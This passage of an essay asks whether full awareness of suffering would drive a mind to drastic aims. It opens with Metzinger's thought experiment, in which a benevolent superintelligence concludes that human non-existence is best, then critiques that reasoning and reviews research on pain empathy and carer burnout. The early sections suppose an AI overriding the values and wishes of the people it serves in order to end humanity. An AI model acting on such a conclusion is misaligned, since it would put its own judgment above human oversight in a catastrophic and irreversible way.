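The superintelligence imagined in Metzinger's *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)* (2017) reaches a conclusion much like the off-switch, and does so without feeling anybody's pain. It has surpassed humanity in science and moral reasoning, and it respects our interests and the values we gave it. Metzinger wants to show that a purely benevolent machine could conceivably reach a conclusion that most people would hate, but he doesn't predict that this will happen.

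The machine studies the lives of sentient creatures and finds that they contain far more suffering and frustration than the creatures could discover for themselves. Hardly any of them achieve even a neutral balance. It also finds that suffering has an urgency that joy lacks, and that it comes with a sense of losing control and of the self losing its coherence. People dimly recognise this urgency when they feel that helping someone in misery matters more than making a happy person happier. The machine infers that we care more about minimising suffering than about maximising happiness. Since nobody can suffer from not existing, it concludes that non-existence is in the best interest of all future self-conscious beings on Earth, and it "decides to act benevolently."

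Metzinger leaves open what the mind does next. He notes that anti-natalists, who think that coming into existence is bad, generally want people to stop having children rather than to kill anyone. Schopenhauer came close to anti-natalism when he wrote that procreation asserts suffering and death anew, but Torres points out that he never explicitly endorsed it.

Unlike Schopenhauer's saint, the machine keeps its original aim, which is to serve our values. It changes only its view of what they require. If its reasoning is sound, it has learned something, and if not, it has made a mistake, but awareness of suffering has not overwhelmed it either way. Someone watching a helpful adviser turn against human reproduction would probably still call it unstable.

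The reasoning has some weak steps. People can think that misery is more urgent than joy and still value joy a great deal, just as a nurse in an emergency department can see the worst cases first without concluding that the others are worthless or that the hospital should never have opened. Nobody can suffer from not existing, but nobody can enjoy it either. The philosopher David Benatar argues that the two differ because the absence of pain is good even if nobody benefits, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody misses it. Raal objects that this assumes what Benatar wants to prove. He sees no reason why an absent pleasure shouldn't be bad if an absent pain is good.

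The machine also needs to explain why most people think their lives are worth living. Metzinger attributes this to "existence bias", an evolved tendency to prolong our own existence at almost any cost. Evolution plausibly gave us such a bias, but it may only explain why people cling to life, and they could still be right to value it. Bias can also lead people to undervalue life. Pearce mentions his own struggles with depression and warns that visions of the future may be disguised autobiography.

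Metzinger accepts that his claim about the balance of suffering might be false, or that we might be able to make it false. In his "Scenario 2", the superintelligence helps people change their brains so that their lives become good on balance, or even free of suffering. He adds that wild animals would remain a problem even if every human became a "vegan Buddha". So even on the machine's own view of suffering, ending the human race is only one option.

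### Who tells the machine what ethics is?

In *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*, Gloor takes existence bias seriously and thinks there are good reasons to put reducing suffering ahead of creating happiness. But he thinks Metzinger has left out the step that decides the outcome, which is telling the machine what counts as ethics. He doubts there is a uniquely correct way to do that.

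Suppose the machine's makers have it infer what people value from what they choose. Most people choose to go on living and many choose to have children, so the machine could never conclude that these choices were biased. Suppose instead they have it work out what people would want if they were better informed and more consistent. The machine could then reach Metzinger's conclusion or a different one, because there are many ways to make someone's conflicting wishes consistent. Two machines with the same information about suffering could therefore give opposite advice.

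Gloor also thinks a person's life goals matter, not only how good or bad her experiences are. Her idea of a perfect life might include rock climbing, with its sore muscles and occasional fear of falling. A machine that tracked only pleasant and unpleasant feelings could record her fear accurately without representing her reason for climbing.

Gloor also considers what to do if the machine insists that it knows our values better than we do. He suggests that people might accept its conclusion if it could persuade them by argument alone, without trickery. If it couldn't, they would have to decide whether to trust the machine's makers or their own sense of what is unacceptable. He doesn't claim to settle this, but he recommends aiming for a future that as many people as possible could support, with comparatively little suffering and safeguards against catastrophic failure. Universal anti-natalism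 would probably not win broad support. Scenario 2 could win it and also keep suffering comparatively low if its designers filled in the details well.

Disagreement doesn't show that the machine is wrong. People have been badly mistaken about ethics before, as Gloor acknowledges. But the machine's understanding of suffering can't settle the matter, because its critics may accept everything it says about suffering and still reject what it infers.

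### How much does suffering count?

A simple sum shows what the machine has to assume. Let *H* be all the happiness in the world and *S* all the suffering, measured on a common scale. Let *w* be the amount of happiness needed to make up for one unit of suffering. A mind that judges the world by adding up experiences will value it at

*H* − *w* × *S*

and will prefer an empty world if the result is below zero. Suppose that *H* is 300 and *S* is 100. If *w* is 1, the world is worth 200 and the mind will want to keep it. If *w* is 5, the world is worth −200 and the mind will want it to end. For a strict negative utilitarian, no amount of happiness is enough.

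A mind fully aware of suffering would know *S* but not necessarily *H*, since it could know every pain in the world and have only a vague idea of the joys. This might make drastic aims more likely, but for a bad reason. If the mind guessed *H* far too low, it could decide to end a world that it would have kept if it had known more.

Experience might help to settle *w* within a single life. Someone who has known both torture and bliss can say how much bliss she would want in exchange for another minute of torture, and we should take her answer seriously. But the world's pleasures and pains mostly belong to different people, and knowing exactly how bad one person's agony is doesn't settle the moral question of whether another person's happiness can make up for it.

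People can all be right about how much anyone suffers and still disagree sharply about whether extinction would be bad. Torres imagines a superintelligence that persuades everyone that Benatar is right, so people freely stop having children and the species dies out over 120 years. Some philosophers think extinction is bad only if the process involves suffering or cuts lives short, so they would see nothing wrong here. Others would call it a colossal tragedy because of all the happiness, art and science that would never exist. Pro-extinctionists, who think it would be better if there were no people, would mostly be very pleased.

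Torres has looked hard at the figures without adopting drastic aims. The paper lists violent deaths, slavery, hunger, child abuse and disease at length. It gives 27,600 cancer deaths a day as three per second, but the correct rate is about one every three seconds. Torres leans towards thinking that the world is very bad and that suffering counts for more than happiness, but is not a pro-extinctionist and wants to prevent catastrophes that could kill everyone. Schopenhauer might say that Torres knows all this only in the abstract. But Pearce, who would press the switch, also knows most of the world's suffering only in the abstract.

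## How much of another's pain people share, and how the strongest sharers fare

Some people feel pain in their own bodies when they watch a stranger have an injection, so they know others' suffering less abstractly than Torres or Pearce do. If Cost is right, and a mind is strained more the more suffering it shares, these people should be worse off than the rest of us. To judge how unusual they are, we first need to know how much of another person's pain an ordinary observer shares.

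### Sixteen couples

Singer and her colleagues scanned women's brains while their partners received electric shocks. HealthDay's *Empathy Not Just an Idea* reports that each of the sixteen women lay in a scanner with her partner seated next to it. Electrodes on each person's right hand delivered short shocks, some painful and some not.

*Empathy for pain involves the affective but not sensory components of pain* (2004) reports that the anterior insula and part of the anterior cingulate cortex were active both when a woman felt a painful shock and when a signal indicated that her partner was getting one. Women who scored higher on empathy showed more activity there. Areas that process bodily sensation, such as the sensorimotor cortex, responded only to a woman's own pain. The researchers concluded that people share the unpleasantness of another's pain but not its sensory qualities.

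The unpleasantness is probably the part that matters for suffering, since patients on morphine sometimes feel the sensation of pain but don't mind it. But activity in these areas is weak evidence that anyone is sharing pain. Krishnan, Woo and colleagues (2016) point out in *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns* that the anterior insula and the dorsal anterior cingulate were among the areas most often active across more than 3,500 brain-imaging studies, whatever the task. Parts of the cingulate that supposedly encode pain can also become active in people born unable to feel it. When a woman sees that her partner is about to get a shock, activity in these areas may reflect alertness or anger at the experimenters rather than shared pain.

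### Same place, different pattern

Two experiences can also activate the same area in different ways. A scanner divides the brain into small cubes called voxels. Suppose an area has four of them, and felt pain produces activity of 2, 0, 2 and 0, while observed pain produces 0, 2, 0 and 2. The average is 1 both times, so the area seems to respond identically. Now give the voxels weights of 1, 0, 1 and 0, multiply each voxel's activity by its weight, and add up the results:

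felt pain: (1 × 2) + (0 × 0) + (1 × 2) + (0 × 0) = 4

observed pain: (1 × 0) + (0 × 2) + (1 × 0) + (0 × 2) = 0

This weighted sum detects felt pain and ignores observed pain.

Krishnan and colleagues did the same with about 100,000 voxels. They applied heat of 46 to 48°C to the forearms and feet of 28 people, who rated how much it hurt. On another day the same people looked at pictures of injured hands and feet, imagined the injuries were happening to them, and rated how much they would hurt. Weights from earlier research on physical pain gave a higher score to the hottest stimulus than to the mildest in all 28 people, but did no better than chance at distinguishing pictures of the worst injuries from pictures of the mildest.

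The researchers then used the picture ratings to find a second set of weights, testing them each time on a person whose data they had left out. These weights distinguished the worst injuries from the mildest in everyone, but did no better than chance with the heat. They relied mostly on brain areas that people use to think about other people's thoughts and intentions. The two sets of weights were almost uncorrelated (−0.03), and the patterns were again distinct in a separate sample of 15 people who received electric shocks.

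Krishnan and colleagues infer that perceiving someone else's pain doesn't use the same circuitry as being in pain. However, their experiment compared felt pain with volunteers' imagined injuries to their own bodies, not with responses to anyone else's pain. The researchers also acknowledge that their method was not the most sensitive way to detect what the two experiences share. *Lonelier people feel less empathic despite intact neural empathy responses after meditation training* (2026) did find similar patterns for felt and observed pain in the insula and cingulate of 54 people, but the similarity could reflect alarm or general unpleasantness rather than pain.

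### A fake painkiller that dulls empathy

If people use their own pain system to empathise, dulling that system should reduce their empathy. Rütgen, Seidel and colleagues tested this with 102 people in *Placebo analgesia and its opioidergic regulation* (2015). They led about half the participants to believe that an inactive pill was a powerful painkiller. Everyone then received painful shocks and watched another person apparently receive them.

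The placebo group rated their own pain 0.79 standard deviations lower than the control group did. They also rated the other person's pain 0.52 standard deviations lower, and their own discomfort at watching it 0.44 lower. Their left anterior insula and midcingulate cortex were less active both when they felt pain and when they watched the other person in pain.

In a second experiment, 50 people took the fake painkiller, and half of them also took naltrexone, a drug that blocks the receptors through which the body's own opioids relieve pain. Those who took naltrexone rated both their own pain and the other person's higher than the rest did, so the drug had apparently blocked the placebo's effect on empathy as well as its effect on pain.

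Krishnan and colleagues found that felt and observed pain look different in the brain, while Rütgen and colleagues found that changing one changes the other. Both can be right if the two responses are different but share a regulator, which might be the body's opioids.

Another, more mundane explanation is that people who find a shock mild may guess that it is mild for others too, and so worry less about them. *Individual differences in vicarious pain as a shift in the self–other boundary* (Li, Racey and colleagues, 2025) mentions a re-analysis that supports this, which linked the volunteers' own discomfort to how much pain they thought the other person was in. Even this explanation would matter for full awareness, because the placebo group seem to have judged the other person's pain by their own dulled pain, although the researchers had told them that the other person had taken no painkiller.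 This fits the idea that a mind needs some experience of pain to judge other people's, but not the idea that it must share each pain as it happens.

Braunstein, Rütgen and Lamm (2026), in *Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain*, tried to rule out the effects of people's beliefs about painkillers. They gave 35 people naltrexone in one session and a dummy pill in another, and described both as contrast agents for the scanner. They expected naltrexone to increase people's own pain and their empathy. Instead, people rated their own pain lower on naltrexone and felt less uncomfortable watching the other person, while their ratings of the other person's pain did not change significantly.

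Pain and discomfort fell together, which Braunstein and colleagues take as evidence of a shared mechanism. People also minded the other person's pain less while judging it to be about as bad, which counts against the more mundane explanation. But the effects were small and opposite to the prediction. The result for discomfort only just reached significance on a two-sided test (p = 0.043), with no correction for testing several outcomes, and a technical fault made the brain scans unusable. The researchers also note that the placebo studies all come from their own laboratory and have not been independently replicated, though others have reported similar effects with the painkiller acetaminophen (paracetamol).

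The dispute therefore remains open. Rütgen and Lamm (2024) suggest in *Dissecting shared pain representations to understand their behavioral and clinical relevance* that people can share pain at several levels, from features specific to pain to general unpleasantness. If my neighbour has a toothache, I might feel bad and have a fair idea of what is wrong without my own tooth hurting. If most sharing is like this, it falls far short of the accurate copy that Zagzebski attributes to God, and we can't learn much from ordinary observers about what such a copy would do to a mind.

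### People who feel it when they see it

Some observers seem to share much more of another's pain. *Consciously Feeling the Pain of Others Reflects Atypical Functional Connectivity between the Pain Matrix and Frontal-Parietal Regions* (2017) cites a survey of more than 500 people in which 27 per cent reported pain-like experiences when they saw someone hurt. Some feel a sharp pain in the same part of the body as the injured person, while others have a more general, nauseating feeling. *Vicarious pain is an outcome of atypical body ownership* (2021) puts the share at about 20 per cent and describes such experiences as far more common than mirror-touch synaesthesia, the condition on which Pearce modelled his superintelligence.

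*Visual perspective and body ownership modulate vicarious pain and touch* (2024) describes two main explanations for these experiences, and both may be true. One is that brain areas that process bodily sensation are overactive. The other is that these people distinguish less sharply between themselves and others. People who feel others' pain also have less grey matter in the right temporoparietal junction, an area that helps people attend selectively to themselves or to someone else.

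Prevalence figures rest on what people report after watching videos of injections and sports accidents. Someone who winces when a skateboarder falls might or might not call the feeling pain. When people repeat the questionnaire, the number of videos for which they report pain is fairly stable (a correlation of 0.63), but whether they feel it in one place or all over is much less stable (0.30).

Li and colleagues thought these people might explain why the brain studies disagree. If only a minority share pain in the stronger sense, averaging over everyone would hide it. They recruited 40 students who felt others' pain and 25 who didn't. In the scanner, arrows and lightning bolts showed whether the student or the experimenter was about to get a shock, and how strong it would be. (The experimenter never got one, though most of the students tended to believe that she did.)

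A computer program trained to tell from brain activity whether the student or the experimenter had been shocked made more mistakes with students who felt others' pain. In these students' left somatosensory cortex, a program trained on responses to the experimenter's pain was also better at recognising the student's own pain. This is some evidence for stronger sharing, but it isn't very solid, because the same kind of program could not reliably detect the experimenter's pain in the first place, and the two groups did not differ in how active their brain areas were overall.

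### How they fare

Students who felt others' pain also had a lower tolerance for shocks. In earlier research, people who felt others' pain reported catching emotions more easily and reacting to them more strongly. Li and colleagues can't say whether this makes people ill, because they accepted only participants with no history of psychiatric disorder, but they did find 40 such young adults who often felt others' pain. Researchers would have to follow people like them for years to find out whether it makes them ill.

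How common these people are tells us a little more. Suppose that one person in four feels others' pain, and that one in ten is depressed. Even if everyone who was depressed belonged to the first group, only

0.10 ÷ 0.25 = 40 per cent

of that group would be depressed, and most of them would not be. So feeling others' pain in this way doesn't usually cause depression, though it might still raise the risk a good deal.

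A blurred boundary between self and other ought to be especially troublesome. *The neural mediators of kindness-based meditation* (2015) describes research in which too much overlap between the two leads observers to become absorbed in their own distress and disengage from the victim. Young children who see someone upset may crawl into a parent's lap to be comforted themselves. If adults who feel others' pain reacted this way, they should have been thinking about themselves while the experimenter supposedly received shocks.

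Li and colleagues found that the students who shared the pain strongly reported thinking more about the other person than the other students did. On a scale from 0 (thinking about yourself) to 10 (thinking about the other person), they averaged about 6.1, compared with 4.3 for the others. This is weak evidence, because it comes from a single question asked at the end of the session. But it suggests that sharing a pain strongly need not turn a person's attention inward, which Hoffman expected to happen once shared distress became too unpleasant.

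Abigail Marsh's group at Georgetown University studies people who give a kidney to a stranger, acting on their concern at considerable personal sacrifice. O'Connell, Brethel-Haurwitz and colleagues (2019), in *Increased similarity of neural responses to experienced and empathic distress in costly altruism*, report that these donors' neural responses to their own distress and to other people's are more alike. Similar responses are not necessarily strong, though, and the finding does not show whether donors are more or less prone to mental illness.

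Even good figures on donors' health would be hard to interpret, because hospitals assess would-be donors psychologically before operating, so people whom distress had made ill might never become donors. Still, donating a kidney takes planning and follow-through, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people who strongly share others' pain are generally paralysed by it.

### Mice that watch a fight

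Researchers use mice to study the effects of witnessing violence day after day, because they can't put people through this. In a procedure that Warren and colleagues introduced in 2013, a mouse sits behind a perforated divider while an aggressive mouse attacks another one. The observer can see, hear and smell the fight, but the attacker can't reach it.

*Not just a witness* (2025) reports that repeatedly witnessing another animal's defeat reduces weight gain, disrupts stress hormones and causes anxiety-like and depression-like behaviour in mice and rats of both sexes. Some of these effects persist, and antidepressants relieve the depression-like ones, according to *Sex-Specific Brain Transcriptional Signatures in Human MDD and Their Correlates in Mouse Models of Depression* (2022). *Vicarious Social Defeat Increases Conditioned Rewarding Effects of Cocaine and Ethanol Intake in Female Mice*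 (2023) mentions studies in which gene activity changed comparably in two brain areas of witnesses and victims.

The witness mouse has good reason to fear for itself, so its apparent breakdown may not be caused by the other mouse's suffering. In *Distinctive behavioral and neurochemical profile of social stress in male and female adolescent mice* (2026), the witness spends the 24 hours after each fight next to the attacker, separated only by a perforated barrier. The comparison mice explored a clean cage instead. A better comparison group would live next to the same attacker but never see him fight. If those mice did just as badly, the harm would come from living beside the attacker rather than from sharing a victim's distress.

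The experiments show that the amount a mouse witnesses does not by itself determine how it fares, whatever it shares with the victim. Some witnesses are resilient to the same exposure that harms others. *Voluntary wheel running prevented the short-term behavioural effects of vicarious intermittent social defeat in female mice* (2025) reports that access to a running wheel prevented those effects.

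### Depression and the ability to look away

Something similar seems to be true of people. *Self-oriented affective empathy is associated with increased negative affect* (2025) tests how well personal distress, empathic concern and perspective-taking predict depression in two samples. People who scored one standard deviation higher on personal distress scored 0.32 standard deviations higher on depression in the first sample and 0.28 in the second. Empathic concern did not detectably predict depression in either. People who were better at taking others' perspectives were slightly less depressed. Strong affective empathy went with more negative feelings only in people whose cognitive empathy was relatively low.

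So distress at others' suffering may be depressing, though concern for them does not seem to be. However, personal distress is a poor measure of how much of others' suffering someone shares. Questionnaires typically measure it by asking whether people lose control in emergencies, which mostly measures how well they cope, and people who cope badly are, unsurprisingly, more often depressed.

The amount of sharing may still matter. *The Dark and Light Sides of Empathy* (2025) found that how much people shared others' emotions predicted their psychiatric symptoms, but how well they understood those emotions did not. Depression could also make people share more, or at least find sharing harder to bear. In *Low Mood Leads to Increased Empathic Distress at Seeing Others’ Pain* (2017), Cao, Dingle and colleagues found that healthy volunteers were more distressed by videos of people in pain when put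 in a sad mood than when in a neutral one, and they replicated the result.

The same doubt applies to brain scans of patients. *Neural Basis of Pain Empathy Dysregulations in Mental Disorders* (He, Bore and colleagues, 2024), a preprint, pooled studies of people with conditions including depression, schizophrenia and autism. Parts of the cingulate and prefrontal cortex responded more strongly to others' pain in these people than in healthy ones. This doesn't show whether the stronger responses came before or after the illness.

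Studies of emotion regulation get closer to an answer. Powell (2018), in *Individual differences in emotion regulation moderate the associations between empathy and affective distress*, found that the link between empathy and distress depends on how people manage their emotions. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Empathy and depression among a Chinese sample*, asked 423 people about their emotional empathy, their depression and their tendency to ruminate, meaning to go over bad feelings again and again. If *D* is depression, *E* is emotional empathy and *M* is rumination, a simple model of how they interact is

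*D* = *a* + *bE* + *cM* + *dEM*

One extra unit of empathy then changes depression by *b* + *dM*, so its effect depends on how much a person ruminates (*M*). With the made-up values *b* = −0.3 and *d* = 0.1, each unit of empathy goes with 0.2 units less depression for someone with a rumination score of 1, but makes no difference for someone with a score of 3. Liu and colleagues similarly found that emotional empathy went with less depression, and that the link was stronger among people who ruminated little or could easily shift their attention.

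Guilt might not depend on how much of another's pain a person shares. Two people can share a friend's grief equally, and only one may lie awake thinking that she should have prevented it. Her belief about her own responsibility keeps her awake, and sharing more or less of the grief wouldn't necessarily change that belief. A fully aware mind might have more of these beliefs than anyone, since it would know about every sufferer it had failed to help.

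On this evidence, how people regulate the pain they share predicts harm better than how much of it they share. The evidence is mostly correlational and comes from people who share a few pains at a time, so it doesn't show that regulation could handle all the suffering there is. One skill that seems to protect people is shifting their attention to something else, and a mind continuously aware of everyone's suffering could not protect itself that way.

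## What repeated exposure to suffering does to the people who work with it

Nurses, trauma therapists and police officers who investigate child abuse can't do their jobs if they turn away whenever the suffering gets too much. They face it for hours a day, often for years, which brings them closer to continuous awareness than any volunteer in a brain-scanning study. In surveys, many of them report being exhausted or troubled by what they have seen, and many others report doing well. It is hard to tell whether the exposure to suffering caused the harm, because they also work nights, carry heavy caseloads and often lack the means to help.

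### Burnout, secondary trauma and compassion fatigue

Psychologists first described burnout in the 1970s. The usual questionnaire for it, the Maslach Burnout Inventory, measures emotional exhaustion, depersonalisation (a cold, impersonal attitude to the people in one's care) and a reduced sense of accomplishment. People can also burn out in demanding jobs that don't expose them to other people's suffering.

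In 1990, writers on trauma therapy proposed a more specific idea, vicarious traumatisation. They argued that a therapist's reaction depends both on the painful things her clients tell her and on her own beliefs about herself and other people. A therapist who has always believed that people are basically decent, for example, may struggle to keep believing it after a year of listening to torture survivors. Of the harms researchers look for in these jobs, vicarious traumatisation comes closest to a change in goals, although a therapist who loses such a belief may still want exactly what she wanted before.

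The American psychologist Charles Figley popularised the term "compassion fatigue". His 1995 work *Compassion Fatigue as Secondary Traumatic Stress Disorder*, listed in the review *Compassion fatigue in helping professions*, equates the two conditions in its title. In 2002 he compared compassion fatigue with "simple burnout", apparently treating them as different things. However, Cocker and Joss (2016), in *Compassion Fatigue among Healthcare, Emergency and Community Service Workers*, describe compassion fatigue as a combination of secondary traumatic stress and cumulative burnout.

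Many researchers now use Beth Hudnall Stamm's Professional Quality of Life Scale (ProQOL). It gives separate scores for burnout, secondary traumatic stress and compassion satisfaction (the pleasure people get from doing caring work well). ProQOL's user guidance page, *Professional Quality of Life Measure*, describes the questionnaire as a screening and research tool that does not provide a diagnosis.

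Some of these workers can be diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder. The DSM-5, the diagnostic manual that the American Psychiatric Association published in 2013, allows repeated or extreme exposure to the details of other people's trauma to count towards the diagnosis. A police officer who reads one child-abuse file after another can qualify. Exposure through screens or pictures counts only if it is part of someone's work, as when a journalist checks footage of a massacre for a broadcaster. The person must also have symptoms, such as intrusive memories and avoidance, for more than a month.

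Critics of the term "compassion fatigue" complain that it is poorly defined and may not describe a fatigue of compassion. A nurse might score high on a compassion fatigue scale because she is haunted by a patient's death, short of sleep or frustrated with her manager, and a high score doesn't show that she cares less than she used to. Hofmeyer et al. (2020), in *Contesting the term compassion fatigue*, observe that nurses use both this term and "burnout" for work-related stress and exhaustion in general. Singer, as mentioned above, prefers "empathic distress fatigue", but this name also assumes a cause, and neither name fits a nurse who is worn out by night shifts.

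The older labels overlap too. When researchers gave psychotherapists a vicarious trauma questionnaire and the Maslach Burnout Inventory, scores on the two were highly correlated. The researchers found little evidence that vicarious trauma was a special hazard of working with trauma survivors.

### How many people are affected?

Estimates of how many people develop secondary traumatic stress from this work depend heavily on the cutoff researchers use. *Prevalence of secondary traumatic stress in nurses* (You, Li and colleagues, 2026) pooled 28 studies of 7,090 nurses in 14 countries. All the studies used the Secondary Traumatic Stress Scale and counted anyone who scored at least 38. By this definition, 57.3 per cent of the nurses had secondary traumatic stress. Rates in individual studies ranged from 22.1 to 84.4 per cent, so the average is a poor guide to the rate in any one hospital.

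A score of 38 is not very high. The scale has 17 questions about the past week, and the answers run from 1 (never) to 5 (very often). A nurse who answered "rarely" (2) to thirteen of them and "occasionally" (3) to the other four would score

(13 × 2) + (4 × 3) = 38

and join the 57.3 per cent. Some of the questions are about things like trouble sleeping, which a rota can cause as easily as a dying patient can. The figure therefore shows that symptoms are common among nurses, and says much less about how many have broken down.

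ProQOL's thresholds have a different problem. According to a copy of the questionnaire from the US Office for Victims of Crime, about 25 per cent of people score above 57 on burnout and about 25 per cent below 43. These cut-offs come from the distribution of scores in a reference group, so about a quarter of that group had to score "high", however well or badly its members were doing.

Other researchers use fixed scores instead. *Factors influencing compassion satisfaction and compassion fatigue among nurses* reports that none of 323 nurses at a large hospital had high burnout or high secondary traumatic stress. About 54 per cent scored low on each, and the rest scored moderate. Lv, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence and risk factors of compassion fatigue in gynecological and obstetric nurses*, pooled 15 studies and reported "moderate to severe" compassion fatigue in 77.6 per cent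 of 6,799 nurses. Counting moderate scores at the hospital too would have raised the burnout rate for the same nurses from zero to about 46 per cent.

Figures for doctors are a little easier to interpret, because some come with a comparison group. Cairns, Isham and Zachariae (2024), in *The association between empathy and burnout in medical students*, cite older research in which 37.9 per cent of US physicians were burnt out, against 27.8 per cent of the general population. So 62.1 per cent of the physicians were not burnt out, and the gap between the two groups was about 10 points. If these doctors would otherwise have burnt out at the ordinary rate, medicine accounts for roughly

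(37.9 − 27.8) ÷ 37.9 ≈ 27 per cent

of the burnout among them. Doctors differ from other people in many ways, so this is only a rough guide, but a count of burnt-out doctors with no comparison group clearly exaggerates what medicine does to them. And medicine includes a good deal besides suffering, such as paperwork.

People who avoid burnout aren't necessarily thriving. *The association between burnout and empathy in intern medical doctors* sorted 95 interns at a South African hospital by their scores on all three parts of the Maslach inventory. It classed 39 per cent as burnt out and only 10.5 per cent as engaged, meaning they scored well on all three. The remaining half were overextended or felt ineffective.

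Content moderators, who decide whether to remove reported posts from online platforms, see some of the worst things people do to each other. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) surveyed 160 moderators at a company that employed about 200. More than a third said they saw child sexual abuse material, and more than three-quarters saw hate speech. On the CORE-10, a ten-question measure of psychological distress over the past week, 24.4 per cent were in the healthy range, 51.3 per cent had low to mild distress, and 24.4 per cent had moderate to severe distress. About a third scored 13 or more, a level associated with clinical depression.

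An earlier survey that recruited moderators anonymously online found moderate to severe distress in 34.6 per cent of them. The rate may have been lower at the company because 80 per cent of its staff answered, whereas the online survey may have attracted more of the people the job had hurt. But the earlier group was also older and had moderated for more than four years on average, compared with less than two at the company, so the longer exposure may have harmed them more.

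### Is it the suffering or the job?

If exposure to suffering were the main cause of secondary traumatic stress, staff who see the most suffering should have the highest rates. A study by You and colleagues found it in 60.6 per cent of nurses in acute and critical care and 50.4 per cent in specialty wards such as oncology and obstetrics, but the difference was not statistically significant. Rates differed much more between hospitals doing similar work. They were 22.1 per cent in one study of intensive care nurses in Jordan and 68.0 per cent in a South Korean one. Critically ill patients presumably suffer about as much in either country, so something else must account for most of this gap, perhaps working conditions or how readily nurses in each country admit to symptoms.

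Rates were 41.8 per cent in studies published before COVID-19 and 63.7 per cent in those published during it. This difference doesn't settle whether exposure to suffering raises the rates, because nurses saw far more people die in those years but also worked longer shifts with fewer colleagues and feared for their own lives.

Workload and lack of control are strong alternative explanations for distress among people who work with suffering. *The Prevalence and Associated Factors of Compassion Satisfaction and Compassion Fatigue* compares nurses in China and the United States using the ProQOL questionnaire. Among the American nurses, 59.4 per cent had low burnout and 69.4 per cent had low secondary traumatic stress, whereas most of the Chinese nurses were in the middle range for both. About 80 per cent of the Chinese nurses worked rotating night shifts, compared with 29 per cent of the Americans.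 Managers set the Chinese nurses' schedules, while American nurses often choose their own. Having little control over when they sleep probably contributes to the Chinese nurses' higher scores, though cultural differences may matter too.

Workload and exposure are hard to separate among therapists, because each extra client adds both work and exposure to suffering. *A Systematic Review of Job Demands and Resources Associated with Compassion Fatigue* describes an earlier review in which caseload, or the number of traumatised clients seen each week, was the only significant work-related predictor of compassion fatigue among mental health staff. To find out whether the workload or the exposure does the harm, researchers would have to compare therapists who see the same number of clients but hear about different amounts of trauma.

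Spence and DeMarco's moderators provide better evidence that exposure matters. Those who saw distressing content every day scored 4.49 points higher on the 40-point CORE-10 than those who saw it weekly or monthly, and 4.68 points higher than those who saw it less often. The researchers call this a dose–response effect. But the two less exposed groups differ by only about 0.2 points, so nearly all of the increase comes with daily exposure. Perhaps people need a few days without such content to recover.

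The direction of cause is also uncertain here, because the survey asked how often moderators saw content that *they found* distressing. Someone who is already depressed may be distressed by a post that doesn't bother a colleague. Half of the 89 moderators who had moved from customer support said the move had improved their wellbeing.

The earlier review of mental health staff also lists a personal history of trauma among the factors that predict compassion fatigue, and Spence and DeMarco cite a similar finding for lawyers who work with traumatised clients. The obvious explanation is that a client's story of assault revives a therapist's memory of her own. If so, her distress comes more from her own past than from awareness of the client's suffering.

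A less comfortable explanation is that a therapist who has been assaulted may be more distressed because she understands the client more accurately than her colleagues do. This could be true if a mind needs some experience of a kind of suffering to know how bad it is, as the case of Mary and the toothache suggests. None of the surveys measured how well the therapists understood their clients, so we can't use them to decide between these explanations.

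### Knowing what to do and being unable to do it

A nurse may also suffer because she knows the right thing to do for a patient but is prevented from doing it, for instance by a staff shortage or a superior. Researchers call this moral distress. The usual measure for health workers lists 27 such situations. People rate how often each one happens to them and how much it distresses them, both from 0 to 4. Each situation's score is the product of the two ratings, and the scores add up to a total of at most 432.

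Yoshikawa, Sukigara and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy as a Conditional Resource*, used this measure with 412 Japanese hospital nurses, along with questionnaires on empathy and burnout. The empathy questionnaire mostly concerns understanding the patient's point of view. Among nurses with similar moral distress, the more empathic ones tended to be less burnt out. But more empathic nurses also tended to report more moral distress about how their hospitals worked, and nurses with more of this distress tended to be more burnt out.

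Two opposing links like these can cancel out or reverse. Suppose each extra unit of empathy lowers burnout by 0.20 directly and raises moral distress by 0.30, and that each unit of moral distress raises burnout by 0.40. (The numbers are made up.) The overall effect of one more unit of empathy on burnout is

−0.20 + (0.30 × 0.40) = −0.08.

In a badly run hospital, where an empathic nurse notices far more that she can't put right, the 0.30 might become 0.60, and the overall effect would be

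−0.20 + (0.60 × 0.40) = +0.04.

Empathy would then protect nurses in one hospital and harm them in the other, even though both groups understood their patients equally well. Yoshikawa and colleagues questioned the nurses only once, so they can't show that empathy came first or that moral distress causes burnout. Exhausted nurses may notice more of what is wrong with their hospital.

Still, if helplessness does some of the harm, carers' experience is weaker evidence about minds in general. A nurse who breaks down because she can't help doesn't show that knowing about suffering would break someone who can. But unless it was extraordinarily powerful, a mind that knew about everyone's suffering would be unable to relieve most of it, and so would be in the same position as the nurse in the badly run hospital.

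### The people who have left

Nearly all these surveys cover people who are still in the job. You et al. found lower rates of secondary traumatic stress in studies whose nurses were older or more experienced, with roughly half the odds for an extra nine years of average experience. The researchers suggest that experienced nurses have learned to cope, which is plausible, but the same pattern would appear if the nurses who couldn't cope had left.

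Suppose that 60 of 100 new nurses are over the threshold. Over the next ten years half of those 60 leave, as do 4 of the other 40. That leaves 30 nurses over the threshold and 36 under it, so the rate among those still working is

30 ÷ 66 ≈ 45 per cent.

The share of nurses affected has fallen from 60 per cent because affected nurses have left, although none have recovered. A survey of the remaining nurses would make long exposure to suffering look safe, even protective.

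Surveys of current staff can also miss the benefits of leaving. If most of the nurses who left felt better within a few months, that would be good evidence that something about the job had been hurting them. But researchers would have to follow the people who quit, which is much harder than handing out questionnaires on a ward.

### Do empathic people burn out?

*Examining the relationship between burnout and empathy in healthcare professionals* (Wilkinson, Whittington and colleagues, 2017) reviewed ten studies of doctors and nurses. In eight, more empathic people were less burnt out, and only one consistently linked more empathy with more burnout. These results are mostly the opposite of what we would expect if sharing suffering wore people out.

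Later reviews have pooled far more people. Cairns and colleagues combined 21 studies of 27,129 medical students and found a weak negative correlation between empathy and burnout (−0.15). In *Impact of Subdomains of Affective and Cognitive Empathy on Burnout Syndrome*, Maximiano‐Barreto, Raminelli and colleagues (2026) combined 29 studies of 11,971 nurses. They expected a positive correlation but also found −0.15, and results varied widely between the studies.

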